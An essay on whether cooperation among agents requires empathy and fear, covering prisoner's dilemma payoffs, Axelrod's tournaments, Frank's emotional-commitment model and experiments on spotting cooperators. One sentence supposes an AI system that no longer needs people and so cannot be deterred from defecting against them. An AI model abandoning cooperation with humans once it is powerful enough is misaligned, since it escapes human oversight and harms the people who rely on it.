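# Whether Cooperation Among Intelligent Agents Needs Empathy and Fear, and What Follows for AI

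## What the question means by cooperation, empathy and fear

Philosophers and social scientists have long explained human cooperation partly by feeling. People help because others' distress upsets them, and they keep their word because they fear what happens to those who break it. Two farmers might agree to help each other bring in the harvest, one field this week and the other the next. The farmer whose corn is already in the barn still turns up for the second week, perhaps because it would hurt to watch a neighbour's crop rot, or perhaps for fear of what the village would do. Two programs that feel nothing can keep a similar bargain for years. They supply each other with data in turn, and each has a rule that cuts off a partner after a missed delivery.

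The contrast raises the question of whether lasting cooperation needs empathy and fear, or only something that serves the same function as these emotions do in people. The answer affects how AI agents should be designed, since they increasingly act alongside people and one another and may have neither emotion.

Whether the two programs cooperate depends on the definition of cooperation. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), defines an agent as an entity, natural or artificial, that perceives its environment, builds a representation of it and acts in pursuit of goals. He defines cooperation as two or more agents acting together for a common purpose or benefit. Kuipers excludes the protocols that route internet traffic because the network's nodes have too little freedom to decide, and a very simple trading program might be excluded too. Game theory uses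 a less demanding definition, in which cooperating means taking the action that helps the other player but leaves oneself worse off, and defecting means declining to take it. This definition makes it easier to compare people with programs because it doesn't require deciding first whether a program has goals.

### The prisoner's dilemma and stable cooperation

Game theorists study the farmers' problem in a stripped-down form, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also uses, they score as follows, the row player's points first:

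| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward, R = 3, and mutual defection gives each the punishment, P = 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) explains that the order T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so two players who each look after their own score both defect. They end with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone.

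The points need not stand for selfish gains. Two charities with different causes can face the same dilemma if each cares only about its own cause, so unselfishness in general does not resolve it. To cooperate, a player has to care about what this particular partner gets, or have some reason to expect that defecting will lose it more points than it gains.

Repeating the game can supply such a reason. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy that game theorists now call GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. Nash noted that GRIM is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed last round. Let δ, the discount factor, be the chance that another round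 follows. A player who keeps cooperating with a GRIM partner expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects from the first round on gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half here.

That meets the requirement that no player should gain by leaving. Stable cooperation must also resist invasion by rare cheats and survive mistakes. Suppose that δ is 0.9, so that a pairing lasts ten rounds on average, and that strategies with higher scores spread through a population. Two GRIM players expect 30 points each, while a newcomer who always defects expects only 14 against a GRIM partner, so cheats stay rare. In a population that cooperates unconditionally, the same newcomer would expect 50 points to the others' 30, and would spread. However, GRIM handles mistakes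 badly. After one lost message or misread move, both players soon earn only 1 point a round from then on. Forgiving rules can restore cooperation after a mistake, and Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs later made some of them famous.

### Senses of empathy and fear

The word "empathy" covers at least three capacities, which do not always occur together. Affective empathy is sharing another's feeling, such as being distressed by their distress. Perspective-taking is working out what another believes, wants or feels, with or without sharing it, and a good swindler is skilled at it. Concern is giving weight to another's welfare in one's own choices. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Against Empathy* (2011), distinguishes concern from shared feeling with the example of a drug addict taking another hit. An onlooker who shared the addict's euphoria would be pleased, while an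 onlooker with concern would worry.

Psychologists have not always distinguished empathy from concern. In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011), Prinz criticizes the psychologist Daniel Batson's well-known research for defining empathy as an emotional response to another's perceived welfare. That definition does not separate concern for someone from feeling on their behalf, so experiments that use it may show the value of concern when they seem to show the value of empathy.

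Concern is also the easiest of the three to write into a program, and the calculation involves no feeling. The agent adds a fraction w of its partner's points to its own. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w. Cooperating has the higher value in both cases when w exceeds two thirds.

Two senses of fear can affect cooperation in opposite ways. Felt fear is an aversive emotion that a threat sets off and that drives avoidance. A person afraid of punishment may cooperate for that reason. Game theorists use "fear" to mean the motive to defect so as not to be the only one who cooperates. Its size is P − S, here 1 point. They contrast it with greed, the motive to exploit a cooperator, whose size is T − R, here 2 points. If T were lowered from 5 to 2, a player who was certain of the partner's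 cooperation would cooperate too, and fear would be the only remaining reason to defect. Fear in this sense is a difference between two payoffs, so a program that compares payoffs can act on it as readily as a frightened person can.

Expecting a sanction means believing that defection will be penalised. In the game above, a guaranteed fine of more than 2 points for every defector makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does. The partner faces the same fine, so the agent also no longer has a reason to expect exploitation. Kuipers calls this coerced cooperation and says the parties need not trust each other, because a credible threat of punishment removes the risk. An agent has to subtract the fine correctly, but it need not dread it. Experiments on punishment can show that people respond to sanctions without showing whether they dread them or only calculate their effect. Kuipers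 also reports a widely held view among legal scholars that most trustworthy behaviour comes from voluntary compliance with social norms rather than from legal penalties.

### What would count as needing an emotion

An emotion is necessary for cooperation if cooperation cannot last without it, and sufficient if cooperation follows wherever the emotion is present. It is merely helpful if it makes cooperation more likely, or possible in more circumstances. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) similarly separates the claim that emotions are necessary for moral judgments from the claim that they are sufficient, because Prinz relies on both to conclude that moral judgments consist of emotions.

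Much of the evidence people cite to show that cooperation needs empathy or fear shows only that these feelings help. For example, if people who feel more empathy also share more, people without empathy might still be able to cooperate in some other way. One clear case of stable cooperation without feeling would refute the claim that all cooperation requires feeling, but not the narrower claim that humans, as they are, need feeling to cooperate.

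GRIM is a functional substitute, a mechanism that does for cooperation what an emotion does, without the emotion. Fear of losing a partner makes cheating unattractive to a person, while a partner's rule of permanent retaliation makes it unprofitable whether or not the agent feels fear. GRIM therefore counts against the claim that cooperation needs felt fear, but not against the claim that it needs some deterrent, because GRIM is a deterrent. Two agents who each give the other's points a weight above two thirds would be a counterexample to the second claim, because they would cooperate without a deterrent, at least until a cheat joined them.

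Claims about function can be circular. If "the function of fear" means whatever keeps agents cooperating, cooperation needs it by definition and evidence could not bear on the claim. The function therefore needs an independent description, such as making defectors lose more than they gain. A substitute may also work only in some situations. GRIM works among players who will probably meet again and can see each other's moves, but it does not replace any guilt or sympathy that keeps a person honest in a single unobserved dealing with a stranger.

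### Hobbes, Hume, Smith and Prinz

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a common power to keep them in awe, and that without one they live in a war of every man against every man. One cause of that war is "diffidence", or distrust: since anyone may attack, the reasonable course is to strike first. This is the fear of exploitation, on a larger scale than in the game. Felt fear, by contrast, favours peace, because the fear of death heads Hobbes's list of the passions that incline people to it. Hobbes also held that promises are not covenants when neither side has any security that the other will perform. But he argued separately that once one party has performed, the other has reason to do the same. Anyone who breaks the agreement, and so declares that such conduct is reasonable, can enter a society of mutual defence only through its members' error, and nobody can reasonably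 count on such errors. This argument relies on the consequences of exclusion, so a being that could work them out without feeling afraid would reach the same conclusion.

In David Hume's example of the harvest bargain, two farmers who have no kindness for each other both lose their crops, because neither can count on the other's gratitude and so neither helps. Hume's solution, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, is the promise, a form of words by which speakers expose themselves to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they break it. A farmer then learns to do a service for another "without bearing him any real kindness". Self-interest first obliges people to keep promises, and moral feeling adds to that obligation only later. Hume uses sympathy to explain why people esteem justice even where it brings them nothing. In *Of the origin of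 the natural virtues and vices*, he compares minds to strings equally wound up, where the motion of one passes to the rest. He concedes that sympathy favours the near over the distant, and says that people correct for this by judging from "steady and general points of view", though their passions often fail to follow. Readers who cite Hume for the view that cooperation begins in fellow feeling therefore leave out the role he gives to self-interest.

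Adam Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by claiming that even the most selfish person has principles that make other people's happiness "necessary to him". He adds that we often feel sorrow at the sorrow of others, and that this is not confined to the virtuous. The first claim describes concern, and the second describes affective empathy. If Smith is right, people seldom face the payoffs in the table above, because enjoying the other player's 3 points changes a player's own payoff. But a feeling can be widespread without being necessary, and the passage gives no reason to think that bargains would fail without it.

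Prinz most directly challenges the claim that moral judgment requires empathy, which he defines as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have. He argues that approval does not consist of empathy, because someone who approves of a gift feels admiration, whereas the recipient feels gratitude. Nor does empathy have to be among the causes of a moral judgment, since people condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim and are outraged at wrongs done to themselves. Children could learn moral rules from punishment, which works through fear, sadness and shame. Prinz also cites research in which empathy led to helping only when it required little or no sacrifice, and he points to guilt and anger as stronger motives. Empathy can also distort decisions. In one of Batson's experiments, people who empathised with a patient moved her up a waiting list ahead of others with a better claim.

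Prinz's argument about motivation is the weakest. In some experiments, participants whom Batson's team had encouraged to feel empathy were willing to endure electric shocks rather than watch another person endure them. Prinz replies that anticipated guilt and the prospect of feeling good might together explain the result, but does not show that they do. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) objects that moral competence involves more than judgment. On development, Claudia Passos-Ferreira disputes Prinz's view in *In defense of empathy*, and *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that empathy may yet prove necessary for at least some forms of morality to develop.

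Even if Prinz is right on every point, the conclusion is narrower than the titles suggest. It concerns moral judgment, and a person can correctly judge that cheating is wrong and still cheat. Prinz also allows that concern may be necessary for morality, and holds that emotions of some kind are essential to it. In this account, other emotions, including fear, replace empathy, so the argument offers no example of cooperation without feeling.

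Such examples have to come from particular cases, in people and in machines. Each case should be described by which emotion the agents lack or gain, how their cooperation changes, and what replaces the emotion. Hume's farmers lack kindness, and their corn rots in the field unless they can exchange promises. Promises get the corn harvested because the threat of losing trust motivates the farmers to cooperate, as affection would have. Hume does not settle whether the farmers dread that loss or merely foresee it, so the example is evidence against the need for affection but leaves the need for fear undecided.

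## Computer programs in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

A program that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma is about the simplest agent that can cooperate without emotion. It stores the moves so far, applies a rule, and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between such programs, and the same short, cooperative program won both.

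### The two tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the first tournament and received fourteen. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, a program that cooperated or defected with equal probability. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest entry and won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move.

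Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, leaving aside the last couple of moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 with one another, so their order within the top eight depended on their scores against the other entries. GRIM, which James Friedman entered, came only seventh because, once a partner defected, it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner would have returned to cooperation. Johann Joss entered a version of tit for tat that defected 10 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated. In its game with tit for tat, one such defection started a run of alternating retaliation, and a second led to mutual defection for the rest of the game, which ended 241 to 236.

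*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports Axelrod's second tournament, whose 62 entrants had received his analysis of the first. They ranged from professors to a ten-year-old hobbyist. They did not know how long the games would last, only that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last (δ = 0.99654). Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Only Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won again, averaging about 435 points a game, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 453. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

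Tit for two tats, a more lenient rule than tit for tat that defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th, partly because of programs such as Tester. Tester defected on its first move. If its partner retaliated, Tester switched to cooperating and played tit for tat from then on. Otherwise it soon settled into defecting every other move, which tit for two tats never punished. Tester came 46th because many of its partners retaliated.

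Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to being nice, retaliating at once, returning to cooperation as soon as its partner did, and being simple enough for others to work out. He also advised players not to be envious. Tit for tat never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot outscore its partner in any single game. It won by doing fairly well with almost everyone. Words such as "nice" and "forgiving" describe patterns of moves here. A "forgiving" program cooperates after a defection, but it has no resentment to let go of.

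Axelrod also simulated later generations, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, did well for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs became rare, it declined too, and by the thousandth generation it had died out. By then tit for tat was the most common program and was still spreading.

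### What a rerun confirms and corrects

The original tournament code is lost, but the Fortran code for the second tournament's entries survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31 percent, so Axelrod's single tournament could quite easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether its partner seems random or mostly defects, and stops cooperating if so.

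Most other rankings moved by three places or fewer. Near the top, only Danny Champion's program moved further, falling from second to twelfth. Its surviving code has a bug that can carry over a count of the partner's cooperative moves from one game to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug, but it is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

More importantly, tit for tat's ranking depended on its opponents. Entrants knew that it had won, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs in the rerun cooperated on 75 percent of moves. When Knight and colleagues put all 63 original programs into a field with 209 others, the best of the originals was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and tit for tat finished below it. Most of the leaders were strategies produced by automated training. They cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents.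 The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, which summarises a study of 195 strategies, likewise describes winners as nice and reciprocal, but also clever and slightly envious, two traits Axelrod had advised against.

Tit for tat is therefore not the best strategy in general. But the case for cooperation without emotion does not depend on which program wins, and the top sixteen in the large field still cooperated on 70 to 82 percent of their moves. One objection to the original tournaments is that people wrote the programs and may have built their own sense of fairness into them. The trained strategies help to answer this objection because training for a high score involves no such sense, although people designed most of the opponents in the large field.

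### How long the relationship must last

As with GRIM, constant defection against tit for tat does not pay if δ, the chance of another round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2. But tit for tat's milder punishment also allows another kind of cheating. A player can defect, cooperate for one round while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again. This earns T, S, T, S and so on, for an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns R/(1 − δ), which is the same as R(1 + δ)/(1 − δ²). Cooperation does at least as well when

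R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Constant defection and alternation are the only alternatives to steady cooperation that need checking, because tit for tat responds only to the last move. A player therefore always faces either a partner about to cooperate or a partner about to defect. If it ever pays to defect against a partner about to cooperate, the best plan is to do so every time, and then either keep defecting or cooperate once to restore the partner's cooperation. When δ is 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, constant defection 6.5, and alternation about 7.8, so GRIM would deter defection but tit for tat would not. The difference is small in practice, because a δ of 2/3 means an average of only three rounds, and Axelrod's games were far longer.

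Above these thresholds cooperation can last, but a long relationship doesn't make it fair or even likely. By the folk theorem of game theory, if the players give the future enough weight, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player averages more than it could guarantee itself, which here is 1 point a round. For example, the first player might cooperate every time while the second defects in every other round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. The threat of permanent defection keeps both players to this pattern, and the first accepts it because 1.5 is better than 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

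Cooperation can nevertheless get started among defectors if a few cooperators meet one another often enough. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and nearly everyone always defects, earning 10 points per pairing. A tit-for-tat player earns only 9 from a defector, so a lone one would do worse than the defectors around it, but it earns 30 from another tit-for-tat player. If a share p of its pairings are with other tit-for-tat players, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, or just under 5 percent.

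### Mistakes and forgiveness

Stable cooperation also has to survive mistakes, and tit for tat handles them badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies the defection while the first copies its partner's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. The table compares this pair with two players that follow another simple rule, win-stay lose-shift, after the same accident.

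| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player's mistake) | defect, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| 2 | cooperate, defect | defect, defect |
| 3 | defect, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate |
| 4 | cooperate, defect | cooperate, cooperate |

Only another mistake can end the tit-for-tat pair's alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. A mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a very long game, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin. Rarer mistakes slow this drift but do not change the long-run average. In a short game with few mistakes, the loss is much smaller.

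Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of each move being misread, and tit for tat still came first, because many rivals were even slower to recover. But when Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 percent chance of each intended move being reversed, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, since entrants would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental errors also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed strict tit for tat, and they recommend generosity as a remedy.

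Generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q is 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so a mistake leads to two further defections on average before cooperation resumes. As mistakes become rare, the average score approaches 3.

The leniency must have a limit, or players would gain by defecting. A single defection gains 2 points at once and loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − q. Cooperation is therefore better only if δ(1 − q) is at least 2/3. This means q can be almost 1/3 when δ is close to 1, but only about 1/4 when δ is 0.9, and it must be 0 when δ is 2/3. Players who are less likely to meet again have to be stricter, so they recover more slowly from accidents.

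Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, score 1, and return to cooperation. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators score as well as everyone else and may become common by chance, which then lets cheats spread. Win-stay lose-shift helps protect against this because a player that defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator scores 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators become less common.

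Win-stay lose-shift does poorly against a persistent defector because it alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. With the standard payoffs, this is worth slightly more than steady cooperation whenever the discount factor δ is below 1, because the higher score comes first. Win-stay lose-shift can resist persistent defectors only if the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is above the average of the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and for defecting against a cooperator (T), and δ is high enough.

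Both rules can restore cooperation after a defection, as forgiveness does, but neither uses the information people usually consider when they forgive, which may include whether the harm was deliberate and whether the offender regrets it. Generous tit for tat forgives at random, so it is as likely to excuse a deliberate defection as an accidental one. Win-stay lose-shift responds only to its own score and will exploit a partner that never retaliates. A better substitute for forgiveness might use evidence about intent, which requires perspective-taking but not shared feeling.

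### Extortionate strategies

The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let a player impose a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. These are called zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra behind them, and some are extortionate. One extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and never after mutual defection. Its average gain above 1 point a round is always three times its partner's. A partner that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points, while the extortioner averages about 3.7. The partner can lower the extortioner's score by defecting, but this also lowers its own, so a partner that only maximizes its own score cooperates anyway.

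Retaliation without feeling can thus enforce exploitation as well as fair exchange. But extortion does poorly once it becomes common, because two extortioners hold each other to 1 point a round. Knight and colleagues added strategies from an earlier tournament of zero-determinant strategies to the entries in Axelrod's second tournament, and the added strategies finished throughout the ranking. The winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy, which takes the larger share of the loss when the two players score less than they would by fully cooperating. It finished ahead of Borufsen's program, generous tit for tat and ordinary tit for tat.

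### What replaces fear, and when it fails

Like GRIM, the successful programs rely on a deterrent other than felt fear. Tester stopped defecting when its partner retaliated, much as a frightened person might, but it did so only because a condition in its code was met. Many other entries could not adjust their behavior in this way. Retaliation affected them either because their programmers expected it and wrote more cooperative programs, or through selection, as low-scoring programs became rarer.

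Retaliation may be harder for people without emotion. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that one of two tit-for-tat players has just defected by mistake. If the other overlooks it, they return to cooperation and the forgiving player expects 30 points. If it retaliates, it starts a series of alternating defections and expects only about 26. Tit for tat retaliates anyway because its rule requires it. A person who calculated the payoffs would let the defection pass, and a partner who foresaw this could cheat more safely. Anger might make a person retaliate even though it loses points. In a program, the fixed rule replaces both the wronged player's anger and the would-be cheat's fear.

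These substitutes depend on circumstances of the tournaments, such as the players' comparable power, since retaliation has to hurt. Suppose a strong player still scored 3 points a round after its partner stopped cooperating. The GRIM threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), would then be (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, so any chance of meeting again below certainty would be too small to deter the strong player from defecting. People would have the same difficulty deterring an AI system that no longer needed anything from them.

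The programs also always knew whose moves they were answering. If a defector could return under a new name after every round, each tit-for-tat player would treat it as a stranger and cooperate, and the defector would score 5 every time. For reciprocity to work, something has to connect a defection with its consequences, whether that is a fixed partner, a reliable identity or a reputation that others can check. An organism that only ever deals with one partner doesn't need to be able to recognize individuals.

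Finally, the games were long. But even in the 200-round games of the first tournament, every entrant knew which move was last, and no one could punish a defection on it. Two players who both reason this way will defect on the last move, and then have no reason to cooperate on the one before, and so on back to the start. A single meeting has the same problem because its only move is the last. The economist Robert Frank argues that emotions make promises believable in such meetings.

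## Robert Frank's argument that emotions make promises believable

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* takes an example from Frank in which two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant. The one who cooks could easily cheat by overstating the cost of the food, and the one who keeps the books could easily cheat by falsifying the accounts. Suppose that neither could ever detect the other's cheating. The threat of retaliation then protects neither of them, however long the partnership lasts, because neither would know they had been cheated. If each friend knows that the other cares only about money, each expects the other to cheat and the restaurant never opens, even though both would have made money from an honest partnership.

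Now suppose that both would feel too guilty about cheating for the money to be worth it, and that each knows this about the other. They can then open the restaurant. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012), a review of Frank's 1988 book, describes guilt as a constraint that operates when dispassionate calculation favours cheating. Frank thinks a person who only calculates cannot get the same result by resolving to be honest, because calculation will favour cheating when the opportunity comes, and the partner can work that out beforehand.

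Anger can support threats in the same way. *Explaining Tastes*, an instructor's guide to a chapter of Frank's textbook, gives the example of a thief who avoids one person and steals from another because the first would prosecute even a petty theft, though doing so would cost more than the goods are worth. According to the guide, a national leader with a known taste for retaliation also deters attacks, but may do great harm by retaliating for an act of aggression that the other side never intended.

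### What guilt changes in the game

With the usual payoffs, guilt that feels worse than losing 2 points outweighs the gain from exploiting a cooperator. But if players feel no guilt about defecting against a cheat, the fear of exploitation remains, and two guilt-prone strangers may both defect because neither knows what the other is like.

Game theorists call the resulting game an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate provided that the other does. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas, and that Frank's game theory and psychology therefore need drastic revision. The disagreement is partly about what to count as a payoff. The two friends still face a prisoner's dilemma if payoffs include only money, but not if they also include guilt. The objection does show, however, that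 guilt alone is not enough, because it makes a person trustworthy without helping that person decide whom to trust. Frank also needs people to be able to recognise one another's character.

### Honest people, opportunists and the cost of inspection

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, developed a model in which people's tastes depend on how well they solve problems of this kind. Honest people cooperate with everyone they deal with, opportunists defect, and the type that earns more becomes more common. *Explaining Tastes* works through a version with payoffs of T = 8, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 0. Let r be the share of honest people.

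If nobody can tell who is honest, people meet at random. When the share of honest people is r, they average 6r, and opportunists average 8r + 4(1 − r), or 4 + 4r. Opportunists earn more at every value of r, so honest people die out. If everyone can see at a glance who is honest, honest people deal only with one another and earn 6. Opportunists can then cheat only one another, earn 4, and die out.

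In the intermediate case, people can identify the types, but only at a cost. In the guide's version, a pair of goggles that reveals everyone's type costs 1 point. An honest person who buys them earns 6 − 1 = 5, and one who takes a chance earns 6r, so buying is worthwhile when r is below 5/6.

| Share of honest people | What honest people do | Honest people earn | Opportunists earn |
|---|---|---|---|
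| Below 5/6 | Inspect | 5 | 4 |
| Just above 5/6 | Trust without inspecting | Just over 5 | About 7.3 |

The share of honest people therefore grows when it is below five sixths and shrinks when it is above, so the population stays near that mixture. There, honest people earn about 5 whether or not they inspect, while opportunists earn 4 when honest people inspect and 7.3 when they don't. The two types never earn exactly the same amount at once, but opportunists also average 5 if honest people inspect about 70 percent of the time.

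More generally, honest people stop inspecting when the expected loss from blind trust, (1 − r)(R − S), falls to c, the number of points they give up to inspect. The opportunists' share is then c/(R − S), which is 1/6 here and would be 1/4 if inspecting took 1.5 points. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* illustrates the same point with the example that defectors would disappear if they were all born with a letter D on the forehead. For honesty to survive, the payoff for cooperating after inspection, R − c, must also exceed the payoff for mutual defection, P. If P rises from 4 to 5.5, as in the guide's example, opportunists earn more than honest people in every mixture, and honesty dies out.

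Real faces are less reliable than the goggles. Suppose that 90 percent of honest people and 10 percent of opportunists look honest, that people lose no points by looking, and that they pair up with others who look as honest as they do. In an evenly mixed population, honest people average about 4.9 points and opportunists 4.7. Honest people do better whenever they make up between roughly 36 and 78 percent of the population, so a population that is about 78 percent honest is stable. Below 36 percent, too many of the people who look honest are opportunists, and honest people die out. If the signal is right only 80 percent of the time, honest people do worse even in the even mixture, averaging 4.1 points to the opportunists' 5.3. Frank's argument can therefore work with an imperfect signal, but with these payoffs the signal must be quite accurate.

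### Why the signal must be hard to fake

If opportunists could look honest whenever they liked, they would look honest as often as honest people do. Honest people would then be meeting partners at random again, and would die out. A signal stays informative only if people who lack the disposition behind it find it harder to produce. Emotional expressions may qualify because people control them poorly. Frank's example is blushing, which may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage where people have to trust one another.

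Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, call Frank's argument the Frank-Hirshleifer model because the economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar one. The model assumes that a single emotion, such as sympathy or gratitude, both moves a person to be generous and produces the expression that others see, so a cheat would have to produce the expression without feeling the emotion.

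Evolution should favour cheats who can send the signal as easily as cooperators do. Manson and colleagues argue that any mutation allowing this would eventually spread. They cite theoretical work in which guilt fails to keep out unconditional defectors even when people can predict one another's behaviour. Frank's defenders can answer that observers evolve too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* recounts Frank's argument that investment in scrutiny should rise with the harm from encountering cheats. It adds that investment in manipulation could likewise rise with the gains from cheating, and that either capacity might outpace the other. Manson and colleagues accept that a continuing arms race could produce frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. This would resemble Frank's stable mixture, although the share of honest people would depend on the state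 of the race.

### Whether strangers can tell who will cooperate

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment on whether people can recognise a cooperative stranger. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe its design in *We can see inside* and combine it with five later studies. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing enforced the promise. Each participant then played once with each of the other two, for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, and predicted their decisions. Players did not learn one another's decisions. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

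When most people cooperate and most predictions are of cooperation, random guesses are often right, so chance accuracy can be well above 50 percent. In one small group in the later studies, 70 percent of the predictions were correct, but chance would have given 74.5 percent. Sparks and colleagues therefore used an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a guesser expects cooperation from someone who cooperates with the odds that they expect it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that the guesses don't distinguish cooperators from defectors. The researchers left out predictions about players who had announced that they would defect, since everyone believed those announcements. They also reanalysed an experiment by Jeannette Brosig.

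| Study | Participants | Conversation before the game | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
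| All six studies combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The combined result confirms the 1993 finding, but the effect is small. If guessers expect cooperation from 80 percent of actual cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they also expect it from about 65 percent of defectors. If honest people and opportunists in the earlier evenly mixed population looked honest at those rates, honest people would find an honest partner 51 percent of the time and earn 3.1 points, while opportunists would find one 49 percent of the time and earn 5.9. Such weak detection could not sustain honesty at those payoffs.

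People usually know a business partner for longer than half an hour, but it is unclear whether longer acquaintance helps them predict each other. The few players in Brosig's study who already knew each other made perfect predictions, while acquainted players in the first study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

The small effect may vanish if people don't talk about the game beforehand. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them that they would play. The players cooperated in 66 percent of their decisions, but their guesses about one another were no better than chance. Another 70 people, who also didn't know about the game beforehand, watched videos of the conversations. Their guesses were more accurate, but significantly better than chance only for players of the opposite sex. The team also did not confirm an earlier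 finding that people who cross their arms, lean back, and touch their hands and face are more likely to keep money for themselves.

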